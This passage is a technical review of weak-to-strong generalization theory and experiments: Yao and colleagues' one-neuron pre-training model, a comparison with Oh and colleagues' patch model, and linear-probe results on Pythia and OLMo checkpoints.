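For a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, this is 0.59. The student would start below the weak model, rise above it, and then fall back to 0.5 if training continued. It benefits from combining two imperfect estimates of θ whose errors are unrelated. Yao and colleagues do not prove this result, and a proof would require controlling the random steps and choosing when to stop training.

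### What the simulations add

Yao and colleagues ran most of their simulations with d = 200, λ = 15 and a weak model whose alignment with θ is 0.5, a distance of 1 from θ. In one experiment, students started with alignments of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 and trained for 2,000 steps. The student that started at 0.1 never outperformed the weak model, while those that started at 0.7 and 0.9 did. But those two started at distances of about 0.77 and 0.45, so they were already closer to θ than the weak model before training.

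Another experiment varied ρ and trained each student for 30 steps. The student outperformed the weak model only when ρ exceeded a threshold. There would be a threshold even without those 30 steps, because PCA recovers v almost perfectly at these settings and the student already outperforms the weak model at the start of training once ρ exceeds about 0.5.

A third experiment, which varied the learning rate, gives better evidence that the student gains from the pseudo-labels. One student started with ρ = 0.4, farther from θ than the weak model, but ended closer to θ than the weak model for learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.001. This fits the arc calculation. With rates above about 0.01, even well-initialized students ended almost perpendicular to θ.

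Yao and colleagues also argue that the useful region is much wider than their proof guarantees, extending to about 50 degrees. In that experiment, they set both ρ and the weak model's alignment to 0.65, an angle of 49.5 degrees. The reported angles of 49.4 to 55.1 degrees are where pre-training left the student, so they do not show where the useful region ends. At these points, the bias φ exceeded the pull toward θ in all three settings, by 18% to 24%.

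They consider the two settings with larger λ successful because μ was greater than φ. For a region of this radius, however, the theorem requires μ to be at least 2.4 times φ. The link function in this experiment, 2 tanh³(z), is also easier than the ones the failure lemma covers, because it increases with z and so has an information exponent of 1.

### Why the patch model works without pre-training

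Lemma 3.2 does not apply to Oh and colleagues' student, even though that student usually has fewer training inputs than dimensions, because its filters receive a different kind of push. In the one-neuron model, a neuron that starts almost perpendicular to θ receives almost no push toward θ.

In the patch model, each hard vector occupies its own patch, so the ReLU can separate its two signs, and each signed vector correlates directly with its class. Training pushes a filter toward ν₁ with the same strength whether its initial alignment with ν₁ is 0.01 or 0.5.

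Putting the noise in a separate patch matters as much as the ReLU. If the noise were added to the hard vectors' own patches instead, whether a filter responded would depend mostly on the noise, and the pushes from ν₁ and −ν₁ would nearly cancel. With the vector length and noise level from Oh and colleagues' simulation, a filter with a typical starting weight would keep only about 6% of its initial push. The push would also be proportional to the filter's alignment, as it is for a target with information exponent 2.

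### Which targets need a warm start

The table compares the patch model with single-index targets on standard Gaussian inputs, which have the same variance in every direction. The labels are not transformed, and in the Gaussian cases the student trains on one new input at a time. The table omits logarithmic factors.

| Signal or target | Initial push at a small alignment u | Training from a random start |
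|---|---|---|
| Hard vector in the patch model | Does not depend on the size of u | Succeeds under Oh and colleagues' conditions |
| Information exponent 1 | Does not depend on the size of u | Takes about d inputs |
| Information exponent 2 | Proportional to u | Takes about d inputs |
| Information exponent 3 or more | Proportional to u² or a higher power | Fails with fewer than about d² inputs |

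A student needs a warm start when its target has an information exponent of at least 3, its sample size is only proportional to d, and its training method cannot extract an easier component from the labels. An enlarged direction can make the difficulty persist at larger sample sizes. With transformed labels, starting in the right subspace is enough for Awano and Suzuki's student, so the warm start does not have to point at the target as closely as Theorem 3.3 requires.

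A warm start can also slow learning. *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) shows this for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that keeps the pre-trained weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. In the paper's single-index model, stronger pre-training can delay learning considerably, even though the pre-trained direction is aligned with the target.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that weak-to-strong generalization can occur without pre-training in some theoretical models, such as those of Oh and colleagues and of Medvedev and colleagues. They claim that pre-training is necessary, but in an appendix they limit this claim to "the context of LLMs" (large language models). Whether pre-training is necessary for LLMs is an empirical question that the one-neuron theorems cannot settle.

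### Language models at hundreds of stages of pre-training

To test the claim, Yao and colleagues used checkpoints saved at different points in pre-training as students, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. The weak models came from the same families and had about 1 billion parameters each. The task was to predict which of two responses people or an AI system had preferred, using one dataset about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Each student made one training pass through 4,000 pseudo-labeled examples.

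Students built on the earliest checkpoints, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, performed poorly. With later checkpoints, student accuracy rose above the weak model's and eventually fluctuated without a clear further gain.

Yao and colleagues also trained linear probes on true labels and compared the probes' accuracy with the students' over the first 50 checkpoints. R² is the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit explains.

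| Model and dataset | R² with probe accuracy | R² with pre-training evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Probe accuracy was the better predictor in three of the four cases. This is not very surprising, because Yao and colleagues trained only a linear output layer on the pseudo-labels and left the rest of each checkpoint frozen. The student and the probe were therefore both linear classifiers on the same model's fixed features and differed mainly in their labels. Better features should make both more accurate.

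The experiment shows that a linear classifier needs good features to outperform its weak model, and that pre-training supplies them. Because no student could change its representation, the experiment does not test feature learning. It also cannot show whether an early checkpoint would have failed if its hidden layers had been trained, which is the case the one-neuron model covers.

Fully fine-tuning the same checkpoints on the same pseudo-labels would address this. Fine-tuning each checkpoint on true labels as well would show whether weak supervision contributes to failures at early checkpoints. A large network with random weights might learn little from 4,000 examples even if every label were correct.
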